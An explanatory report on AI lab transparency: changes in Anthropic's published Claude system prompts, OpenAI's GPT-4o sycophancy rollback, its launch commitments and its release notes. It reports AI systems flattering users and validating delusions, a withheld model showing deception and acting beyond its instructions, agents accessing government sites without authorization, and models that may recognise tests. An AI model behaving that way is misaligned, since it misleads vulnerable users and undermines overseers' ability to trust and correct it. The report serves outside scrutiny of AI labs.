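Willison also noticed that the new rules appeared within days of reports that two music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. The timing suggests a connection, and a company facing such a suit has an obvious reason to stop its chatbot from reciting lyrics. Willison suggested that Anthropic added the ban on drawings because Fable had become good enough at drawing with code for copying to be a problem.

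Later entries complicate the legal explanation. Anthropic revised the prompts for Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 in October and November but didn't add the ban on lyrics to either. If lawyers had asked for the rule, they would presumably have wanted it in every model. The rule could be in unpublished instructions for those models, or Anthropic could rely on other controls, but outsiders can't tell which.

#### The missing rules about dependence

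For people worried about chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, the most important change is that Fable 5.1's prompt leaves out several passages on the subject that were in Fable 5's. In the earlier prompt, Anthropic wrote that Claude doesn't want to foster over-reliance or encourage continued engagement. Claude was never to thank someone merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking, and was to avoid repeating its willingness to continue. Fable 5.1's prompt does keep a narrower rule that Claude must not ask people to stay once they are ready to leave.

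Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, considered two explanations for the removal. At best, the rules had made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and at worst, they had led people to use Claude less and Anthropic wanted those users back. Anthropic might also have trained the restraint into the model, making the written rules unnecessary. Opus 5's prompt already lacked the paragraph in July, more than five weeks before Fable 5.1 came out, so Anthropic probably didn't remove it because of a problem specific to Fable.

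Outsiders can use the diff to decide which behaviour to test, but not to determine whether Claude now encourages dependence. Anthropic loosened only some of the published wording on wellbeing. In the same prompt, it added a rule that Claude must not tell people that self-harm works or helps, even when they say so themselves. Breunig hoped the rule would override the model's trained tendency to please people.

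#### A deletion that probably wasn't one

Fable 5's published rules let Claude give an abusive user a single warning and then close the chat with a tool called end_conversation. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention the tool. Anthropic wrote instead that Claude deserves respectful engagement and doesn't become increasingly submissive when someone abuses it. A reader who saw only the diff could easily misread it as showing that Anthropic had dropped the procedure for ending chats.

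When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, however, the model described it in detail. By its account, it would first try several times to redirect the conversation, then warn the user, and end the chat only if the abuse continued. It also described these rules as coming from a separate block of text that follows the core prompt. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one gave details of a tool that isn't in the published prompt, so Anthropic had most likely moved the rules to text it doesn't publish.

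Deleted lines can also come back. The Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model no longer had the habit of using those words. Anthropic restored the instruction in the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Either the habit had come back or training had never fully removed it, so a deletion doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has solved a problem.

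### How Willison made the changes easier to follow

Anthropic publishes each prompt as a block of text on a documentation page, without the commits and ready-made diffs that xAI's GitHub repository provides. In April 2026, Willison had Claude Code split the archive into separate files and load them into Git, the version-tracking software behind GitHub. Each commit has an artificial date that matches the one Anthropic gave the prompt (Willison, 2026, *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*). Readers can then compare any two versions or find when a line first appeared.

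In September, Willison had Fable 5.1 build a better version. Its file for each model family shows how the prompt changed from one release to the next, and its files for individual models show the revisions in between. A program updates the repository daily. Fable 5.1's prompt recommends three independent websites on reducing the harm from drugs. Willison ran a script on the collection and confirmed that no earlier published prompt had linked to a site outside Anthropic's own.

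Since diffs are tedious to read, the program sends each one to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, along with the full text of both prompts. It asks Luna to pick out new rules, dropped or loosened rules and anything surprising, and to skip routine changes such as model names and product lists. Luna was cheap, but Willison chose it mainly so that Claude wouldn't summarize its own prompts, in case their contents affected its opinions. Anyone can subscribe to the summaries as a feed.

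Luna reduced the Fable diff to five points. One was the removal of the rules about dependence, so a subscriber without time to read the full instructions would have learned about it. Another was that the new wording replaced the procedure for warning users and ending conversations. That was accurate about the published text but, if Fable 5.1's own account is right, misleading about the product. Luna was also told to skip product lists, so it might miss a change like the one to Fable's safety measures, which is in the section on Anthropic's products.

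The artificial dates have a drawback too. They come from Anthropic, so they can't show whether it posted a prompt late.

### What does Anthropic leave out?

#### Tools and features

The archive has never been complete. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) wrote in May that Anthropic published "most of" the prompts for its chat models, and relied on a leak for the instructions about tools. Those instructions were still missing in April 2026, when Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got descriptions of 23, for tasks such as searching the web, creating files, checking the weather and looking through past chats. In the published prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude to look for a suitable tool before saying it couldn't do something, but didn't include its descriptions of the tools.

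Other text depends on which features a user has switched on. According to Fable 5.1's answer to Willison, Anthropic adds blocks about memory, past chats, web search, citations and file creation after the core prompt. Breunig used a leaked, fuller copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt to see what had changed in some of these blocks. The leaked passages that Breunig quotes match Anthropic's published text wherever the two overlap, which makes the rest of the leak more believable but doesn't prove it accurate.

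One change in the leaked text affects privacy. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in its app release notes that Claude's memory would leave out sensitive topics, such as health or beliefs, unless users chose otherwise. The leaked prompt defines what counts as sensitive. The Fable 5 version listed income, debts, balances and similar details, while the more exact Fable 5.1 version allows Claude to store the amount of someone's rent or mortgage payment, the name of their bank and their savings goals. Breunig took the extra detail as a sign that people were often asking Claude about money. Users could have learned more from the leak than from the official archive about what Claude might remember of their finances.

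Anthropic also rewrote the search instructions. It replaced the suggested number of tool calls, one for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research, with an instruction to use as many as needed. Breunig guessed that newer models had been following the numbers too literally. The change could affect how thoroughly Claude checks an answer, but it doesn't appear in the published diff.

Anthropic can insert further text during a conversation. The published prompts list six reminders and warnings that it may send when a classifier, a program that sorts messages by type, flags something. The prompts include their names, such as "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder", but not their wording. The "ip_reminder" presumably concerns intellectual property, and might be one reason Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 have no published ban on lyrics.

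#### Products outside the archive

Anthropic doesn't publish the system prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its app for delegating office work, so its official archive didn't include the line that made Claude Code worse at programming in April 2026. Outsiders have compiled their own record of Claude Code's prompts, which are easier to obtain because developers install the tool on their own computers. By June 2026, Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) listed 515 of them, with a log of changes. Anthropic has described some changes in general terms. Staff member Tariq Shihipar said the company had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 percent because its newest models work better with less instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

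Developers can paste a published prompt into the API to imitate the Claude app, but their copy will lack the tools, feature blocks and reminders.

Even in the app, a user may look up the wrong prompt, because safeguards redirect some questions from Fable to Opus 5. Most of these questions are on subjects such as cybersecurity, where a powerful model could do damage. Anthropic estimates in the Opus 5 prompt that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. A user who chose Fable but got an answer from Opus 5 would need to read the Opus 5 entry.

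#### The unpublished versions of the core prompt

By November 29, 2026, Anthropic had added a notice to the index page about a larger omission. It publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, and Claude gets that version only in "some chats with web search turned off". In all other chats, including every chat with search on, Claude gets a version that outsiders can't read. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions there are, how they differ or what share of chats gets the published one. Because only some chats with search off get the published version, users who turn search off still can't be sure which prompt Claude received.

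The notice wasn't on the page on August 16, so Anthropic added it within the following three and a half months. Willison studied the rearranged archive on September 2 and complained about unpublished blocks but didn't mention other versions of the core prompt, which makes a date after September 2 more likely.

The practice could be much older than the notice. Anthropic's published prompts have long contained wording that makes little sense when search is on. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic instructed Haiku 4.5 to answer questions about current events from memory and then tell the user to turn on web search. Claude would have needed different instructions if search was already on, and Anthropic could have supplied them in a separate block or in a different version of the core prompt. Outsiders reading the archive that January could not tell which.

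## What did OpenAI promise after the GPT-4o rollback, and can anyone check that behaviour problems block launches?

OpenAI's most ambitious promise after the GPT-4o rollback, made in May 2025, was that bad behaviour would be enough to stop a model's release, even if users in trials liked the model. Outsiders can read the prompts that xAI and Anthropic publish, but they can't observe OpenAI's launch decisions. By late 2026 there was one clear public case of OpenAI holding back a model because of its behaviour. The problems were deception and overstepping instructions rather than flattery, and the public learned of the case from a newspaper.

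### From the rollout to the postmortem

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. In the April 25 release note, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds and called the model "more proactive", which would not have warned anyone about behaviour problems.

Users soon noticed the change. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, collects some of their reports. ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick. It told someone it was proud of them when they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Another person said that after an hour of conversation, it insisted they were a divine messenger.

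OpenAI monitored feedback and usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began the day-long rollback on Monday, April 28. On Tuesday it added a short release note that gave sycophancy as the reason. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days of bad answers could have reached many of them.

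In that first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison found the post "relatively thin" and was much happier with the postmortem that followed on Friday, May 2, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The postmortem was also franker about the harm. OpenAI had described the update as subtle a week earlier, but now acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

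### Why didn't OpenAI's checks stop the update?

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so this release was fairly routine. Staff combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including ones that drew on user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes may have made the model sycophantic.

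The reward signal based on users' ratings is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.45. If the main signal counts for only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62, and training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave these signals, but they illustrate its statement that the changes had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check.

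The system prompt may have been another cause. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. OpenAI's postmortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. If McLaughlin was right, outsiders could have examined the prompt had OpenAI published it, though the wording might have looked as harmless as Claude Code's word limits did.

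Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of messages. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", which meant spending time chatting with the model. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception too, but mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

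None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI later called its decision to launch despite testers' unease "the wrong call".

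The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just started using in training. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test. When the testers disagreed with the A/B results, their judgment was the more independent evidence.

Staff had also raised concerns about users' welfare before April. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a study OpenAI's safety researchers did with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't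 prove that it harmed them.

The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI therefore had warnings before the April update, but no rule required anyone to act on them.

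### The commitments of May 2

OpenAI's postmortem contains the commitments below. The second column shows whether someone outside the company could establish that OpenAI had kept each one.

| Commitment | Can an outsider verify it? | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block it | Only if a decision becomes public | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
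| Block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good | Only if a decision becomes public | No clear case |
| Make sycophancy tests part of the launch process | Partly, from published scores | Scores in GPT-5's system card |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch | Partly, since the volunteers would know | No mention in the release notes up to August 2026 |
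| Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing | No | None |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Partly, from system cards | New sets of test conversations |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly, from published tests | Guo and Wolfe's test scenarios |
| Announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not | Partly; outsiders may catch an unannounced change but can't rule one out | Dated release notes |
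| Explain known limitations when announcing updates | Yes, by reading the announcements | Present in a June 2025 note on voice mode, missing from most 2026 notes on the Instant models |

Outsiders can check what OpenAI tells them much more easily than how it weighs evidence before a launch, which is where it went wrong in April. Some of the commitments are also loosely worded. OpenAI promised to "formally consider" behaviour problems as blocking concerns, but it would keep that promise if staff considered a problem and launched anyway. It also said it would communicate model updates whether subtle or not, then said only that it would try to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT.

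The commitment to block launches on qualitative signals is firmer. OpenAI wrote that it would do so "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which fairly describes the choice it faced in April. Under this rule, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the update. OpenAI didn't say how much unease would be enough, how many testers would have to share it, or who would decide.

OpenAI also made other promises in its first explanation, and some are easy to check because they led to visible features. It said users would be able to choose from several default personalities, and by January 2026 ChatGPT's settings offered a choice of style and tone. It said it was exploring "democratic feedback", and in September 2025 it revised the Model Spec partly in response to public comments. These measures give people more influence over ChatGPT's manner, but they wouldn't stop OpenAI from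 launching a faulty model.

Georgetown Law reviewed the commitments at the end of July 2025 and concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried them out. The company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In its brief, Georgetown asked who had authorized the April launch, which tests the model had taken, what score it had needed to pass, and how OpenAI had told users that they had been getting answers the company considered a safety concern.

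### Sycophancy scores in the system cards

OpenAI answered part of this eight days later, when it launched GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card lists three models' sycophancy scores on conversations resembling real ones, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also measured the fast model on real traffic in early A/B tests. In a random sample of answers, sycophantic ones were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to start testing for sycophancy. The A/B tests also became more useful, because staff now checked the answers for flattery as well as asking whether people liked them.

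The scores are less helpful for judging whether sycophancy can block a launch. OpenAI didn't state a pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.145 would have stopped GPT-5. It also didn't include a score for the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April, which would have shown whether the new test could have caught the fault it was meant for. Outsiders can't run the test themselves because they don't have the test conversations and the scoring method.

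OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce flattery, but it means the model was trained on something very like the test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, compares the result to a person who learns that obvious flattery puts others off and starts to hide it, which makes the flattery more dangerous. The commentary still calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement for now, but raises a concern about later models. If the scoring method misses subtle flattery, training against it could leave that flattery in place while the scores improve. The A/B results don't rule this out, because they could miss subtle flattery too if OpenAI scored those answers in the same way.

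When GPT-5 launched in August, OpenAI said it was still developing reliable tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests for this and other subjects, and used them to compare the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on October 3. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. Because OpenAI created these tests for the October update, they could not have blocked GPT-5's launch in August.

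OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, covers GPT-5.2. Its baseline safety tests cover hallucination, deception, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but not sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without publishing a score, but readers can't use the published tests to tell whether GPT-5.2 was more or less flattering than GPT-5. They can compare deception rates. OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers in real traffic before release, slightly less than for GPT-5 and significantly less than for GPT-5.1.

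#### Regressions that didn't block a launch

The cards do show that OpenAI launches models with known regressions. GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests involving threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged it low in severity. The company launched the model and said it would work on both problems. The fast model was also worse at following the company's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, and OpenAI promised a fix.

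GPT-5.2 Instant was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.1 Instant in some cases, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates. The model also refused fewer requests for sexual text, so OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored better on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm than GPT-5.1, which people had already been using.

A rule that blocked every regression would block nearly every launch, and some low scores have innocent explanations. In the *GPT-5.5* system card, for example, OpenAI traced a poor score on hate speech to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. So whether a problem is "launch-blocking" depends on how serious staff think it is, and the cards rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to make the same judgment. OpenAI has published clearer limits for catastrophic risks. Under its Preparedness Framework,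 a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm counts as "High" capability and requires special safeguards. The sycophancy section of GPT-5's card has no comparable limit.

Other behaviour problems became public only after release. In June 2025, five weeks after the postmortem, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that had been in use for less than a week. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI told users about the rollback, but its checks before launch had not stopped the update.

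In a milder case, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and on March 16 announced an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing encourages people to keep chatting, so it partly resembles the April 2025 problem. Either the launch review missed it, or staff noticed it and didn't think it was worth a delay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

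On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

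The decision fits the first commitment in the table, because deception was one of the behaviour problems that OpenAI had said could block a launch. In spring 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but by autumn 2026 it was willing to cancel a planned flagship release at least partly because of deception. It is unlikely to have cancelled such an important product just for publicity, though it may have welcomed the credit for its caution.

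It's harder to say whether the 2025 promise influenced OpenAI's decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was already under pressure over models that acted without permission. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI might have stopped the model for these reasons even without a promise about sycophancy.

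GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests, whereas the April 2025 GPT-4o update had good test results and the main evidence against it was unease among expert testers. NPR mentions that OpenAI's researchers voiced concerns about Astra, but they had poor scores to support those concerns. The public still has no clear example of OpenAI keeping its promise to stop a model because testers felt uneasy, even if it tested well and pleased users.

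A late or limited release may have nothing to do with a model's behaviour. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users on July 9. Someone who saw only the slow rollout could easily have thought that OpenAI's own reviewers had delayed the launch.

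### Why a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace

Most chatbot updates have no public name or release date before they launch. Staff train a candidate, test it and change it if they find a problem. If a reviewer had rejected the GPT-4o update on April 23, 2025, OpenAI would probably have adjusted the reward signals, trained another version and released it weeks later. The release note would have described the version that passed. A few users in the A/B test might have noticed that ChatGPT had been unusually flattering for a while, but they could not have known why it stopped.

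A company also has little reason to announce that it has rejected a model. An announcement would reveal its plans and difficulties to competitors and might worry customers who use similar models. GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual because it had a name and a planned release date, and because journalists found out about the decision to reject it. None of this applies to a minor personality update, the kind that caused the trouble in 2025.

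When a bad update reaches users, outsiders learn that the checks failed or that staff accepted the risk. If the checks work, outsiders usually see nothing, just as they would if OpenAI had abandoned the promise and had no further disasters. They can therefore infer little about whether the rule works from a long period without a scandal or from a lack of known blocked launches.

Good test results alone can't fill the gap. In September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and told readers to consider evidence that the model can sometimes recognize when it is being tested. A sycophancy score would have the same weakness if a model flattered people less when it recognized a test.

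More formal reviews could at least create records for someone to inspect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes one review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next stage. A safety case could show what the reviewers knew and why they approved a model, but it would help the public only if OpenAI published it or let someone independent read it. OpenAI also has a process for disclosing incidents, but a model that reviewers stop before release may never cause one.

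Jackson credits OpenAI for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Even someone who would leave that decision to OpenAI might want an outsider to check how it was made. OpenAI announced a first step toward such checks two days before it described its release reviews. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes and the publication of findings.

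Assessors with this kind of access could learn things a system card omits, such as whether staff objected to a launch and what happened next. But their stated subjects don't include ChatGPT's personality or its ordinary updates. To check the May 2025 promise, they would need the records of a launch where the numbers looked good but the testers were uneasy.

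## Has OpenAI announced its model changes since May 2025?

OpenAI has announced most of the changes to ChatGPT's models that outsiders know about, but in at least three cases it published a note only after the change had reached users. Its announcements are spread over two pages, and neither is complete. Since June 2025, it has no longer listed known limitations when it updates a model.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce updates, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain known limitations. Readers can check this promise against what OpenAI has published since, mainly in its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI added 31 entries there between May 12, 2025, and August 18, 2026. Thirteen introduced models or made them available in more places, four retired older models, and four described revisions of the Model Spec. In the other ten, OpenAI announced or acknowledged a change in how something already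 in ChatGPT behaved.

The table below covers those ten. A description counts as specific if a reader would know from it what to look for in ChatGPT, and as vague if it mentions only general qualities. These grades are judgment calls, and another reader might grade one or two differently. The table includes the March 3, 2026, entry because OpenAI titled it an update, although it introduced a new model version.

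| Date of note | Date of change | What changed | Description | Limitations listed? | Prompt text shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | Not given | GPT-4o's instructions for creating images | Specific | No | No |
| June 6, 2025 | Less than a week earlier | o4-mini's answer length; OpenAI was withdrawing the update | Partly specific | No | No |
| June 7, 2025 | Same day | Voice mode's intonation and translation | Specific | Yes | No |
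| October 3, 2025 | Same day for the model; earlier for the routing | GPT-5 Instant's replies to people in distress | Specific | No | No |
| January 22, 2026 | Same day | GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality | Vague | No | No |
| February 4, 2026 | January 10, February 3 and February 4 | GPT-5.2's thinking time | Specific | No | No |
| February 10, 2026 | Same day | GPT-5.2 Instant's style and tone | Partly specific | No | No |
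| March 3, 2026 | Same day | GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy, tone and web answers | Partly specific | No | No |
| March 16, 2026 | Same day | GPT-5.3 Instant's teaser phrases | Specific | No | No |
| May 28, 2026 | Same day | GPT-5.5 Instant's style and length | Partly specific | No | No |
| **Total: 10** | **3 wholly or partly late** | | **5 specific, 4 partly, 1 vague** | **1 of 10** | **0 of 10** |

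"Same day" means that OpenAI wrote in the present tense and gave no other date. The ten entries can't show what share of its changes OpenAI announced, because changes that nobody mentioned can't be counted. But the entries give a fair idea of how much a regular reader would have learned.

### How specific are the notes?

The March 16, 2026, note on GPT-5.3 Instant's teaser phrases is the most useful of the ten and one of the shortest. OpenAI gave examples, such as "I can tell you these three things that…", so anyone with saved chats can count how often those phrases appear before and after that date. By announcing a reduction in the phrases, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had been using them.

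OpenAI opened the notes of February 10 and May 28, 2026, much less helpfully, saying that each update was meant to improve "response style and quality", a phrase that could describe almost any change. Both notes then became more specific. In February, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Instant would more reliably put the most important information first, and in May that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer answers that were too long or full of bullet points. Still, a reader could not have learned from either note whether the model had become more likely to agree with a mistaken user. The note on the sycophantic update of April 2025 had the same weakness.

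The January 22 note is the vaguest. OpenAI wrote that a new system prompt would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but it published neither the new instructions nor the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI had cited the difficulty of measuring changes in a model's answers. That excuse is much weaker for a prompt, because OpenAI could have published the lines it changed even if it couldn't predict all their effects. It also didn't publish the changed lines in May 2025, when it edited GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image tool when someone asked for a picture.

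In February, nineteen days after the January prompt update, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Instant's answers would be "more measured and grounded in tone". This update also applied to the API, where developers write their own instructions, so it probably changed the model itself and not just ChatGPT's prompt. It may have corrected a January prompt that had made the model too chatty, or the two updates may be unrelated. OpenAI didn't connect them in its notes, and outsiders can't tell without the text of the January prompt.

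Even so, the notes have improved. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI announced four updates to models already in ChatGPT. It described the August 12 update to GPT-4o only as one that users tended to prefer. For the November 5 update to GPT-4o mini, it said who would get the new version but not what had changed. In each of the ten later entries, OpenAI named at least one change. It has also used the page to admit mistakes, which it didn't do in 2024.

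OpenAI was already announcing some model changes before its May 2025 promise, so the promise can't be the only reason for the later announcements. In January 2025, three months before the sycophancy incident, OpenAI told users that GPT-4o had become "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage".

### What happened to the known limitations?

OpenAI listed known limitations in three announcements in June 2025. On June 7, it warned that the new voice mode could cause small drops in audio quality and, in rare cases, produce sounds resembling ads, gibberish or background music. On June 10, it listed features, such as image generation, that didn't work with its new o3-pro model. On June 13, it wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a separate page for the whole product, that its improved search might give longer answers and sometimes display the model's reasoning for simple questions.

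No later model update on either page has such a list, although the ChatGPT notes run to October 30, 2026. OpenAI still mentions the limits of individual features. In October 2026, for example, it warned that transcripts of uploaded audio might contain errors.

OpenAI knew of some limitations that it didn't list in its release notes. Its system card for GPT-5.2 disclosed the Instant model's weaknesses on jailbreaks and sexual text. The ChatGPT release note of December 11, 2025, which introduced the same model, praised the model's how-to guides, technical writing and translation but left out both weaknesses. Concern about helping people exploit them would be a more reasonable motive for the omission if OpenAI hadn't already published them. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use ChatGPT is more likely to see the release note than the system card.

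### Two pages, neither complete

Someone who followed only the *Model Release Notes* would have missed several of the largest changes to ChatGPT. The next table lists changes that OpenAI announced in the ChatGPT notes but not, at the time, in the *Model Release Notes*.

| Date in the ChatGPT notes | Change | First trace in the *Model Release Notes* |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5's default personality became warmer | None |
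| September 17, 2025 | The default thinking time for Plus subscribers went from Extended to Standard | A mention of the new setting on February 4, 2026 |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking replaced GPT-5 | Their retirement, on March 11, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 arrived; free and Go users lost automatic switching to the Thinking model | The personality update of January 22, 2026 |
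| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model | The style update of May 28, 2026 |
| June 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant became readier to change its approach when users push back | None |
| August 6, 2026 | OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in chat and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free and Go users | None |

The ChatGPT notes have gaps too. They omit the o4-mini rollback and the May 2025 edit to GPT-4o's instructions, which OpenAI put in the *Model Release Notes*. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would post news about Codex, its programming tool, on a third site, for developers.

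The ChatGPT notes also cover many things besides models. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI posted sixteen entries, on subjects such as subscription plans, meeting notes and shareable profiles, and only one introduced a model. A user looking for changes in behaviour has to find them among announcements about sticker packs and payment methods.

#### The warmth update

The August 2025 note on GPT-5's personality is the closest OpenAI has come to the kind of announcement it promised after the sycophancy incident. After users complained that GPT-5 seemed too reserved, OpenAI wrote that it was making the model warmer and gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of what people would see. It reported that its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, but acknowledged that making a model warm without making it sycophantic was an unsolved research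 problem.

OpenAI's reassurance was narrower than it looks, because OpenAI defined sycophancy in the note as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and the April 2025 update had done worse than flatter people. OpenAI also didn't give the new scores. The examples are debatable too, since three months earlier Anthropic had told Claude never to begin by praising the user's question.

Readers can follow ChatGPT's tone over six months by combining the two pages. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August, described GPT-5.1 as more conversational in November, and made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational again in January before moving toward a "measured" tone in February. It described each step mainly by comparison with the previous version. Changes too small to worry anyone individually could add up to a large one, and neither page has a comparison over a longer period.

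#### Pushback and facts

The June 24, 2026, note describes a change that could easily affect sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that when users added constraints, clarified what they meant or pushed back on an answer, GPT-5.5 Instant should adapt "instead of repeating its original approach". Most people want this when the model has misunderstood them, but if the model was right the first time, adapting to pushback may mean giving in. The note doesn't mention sycophancy tests, though one sentence about them, like the one OpenAI included the previous August, could have settled the question.

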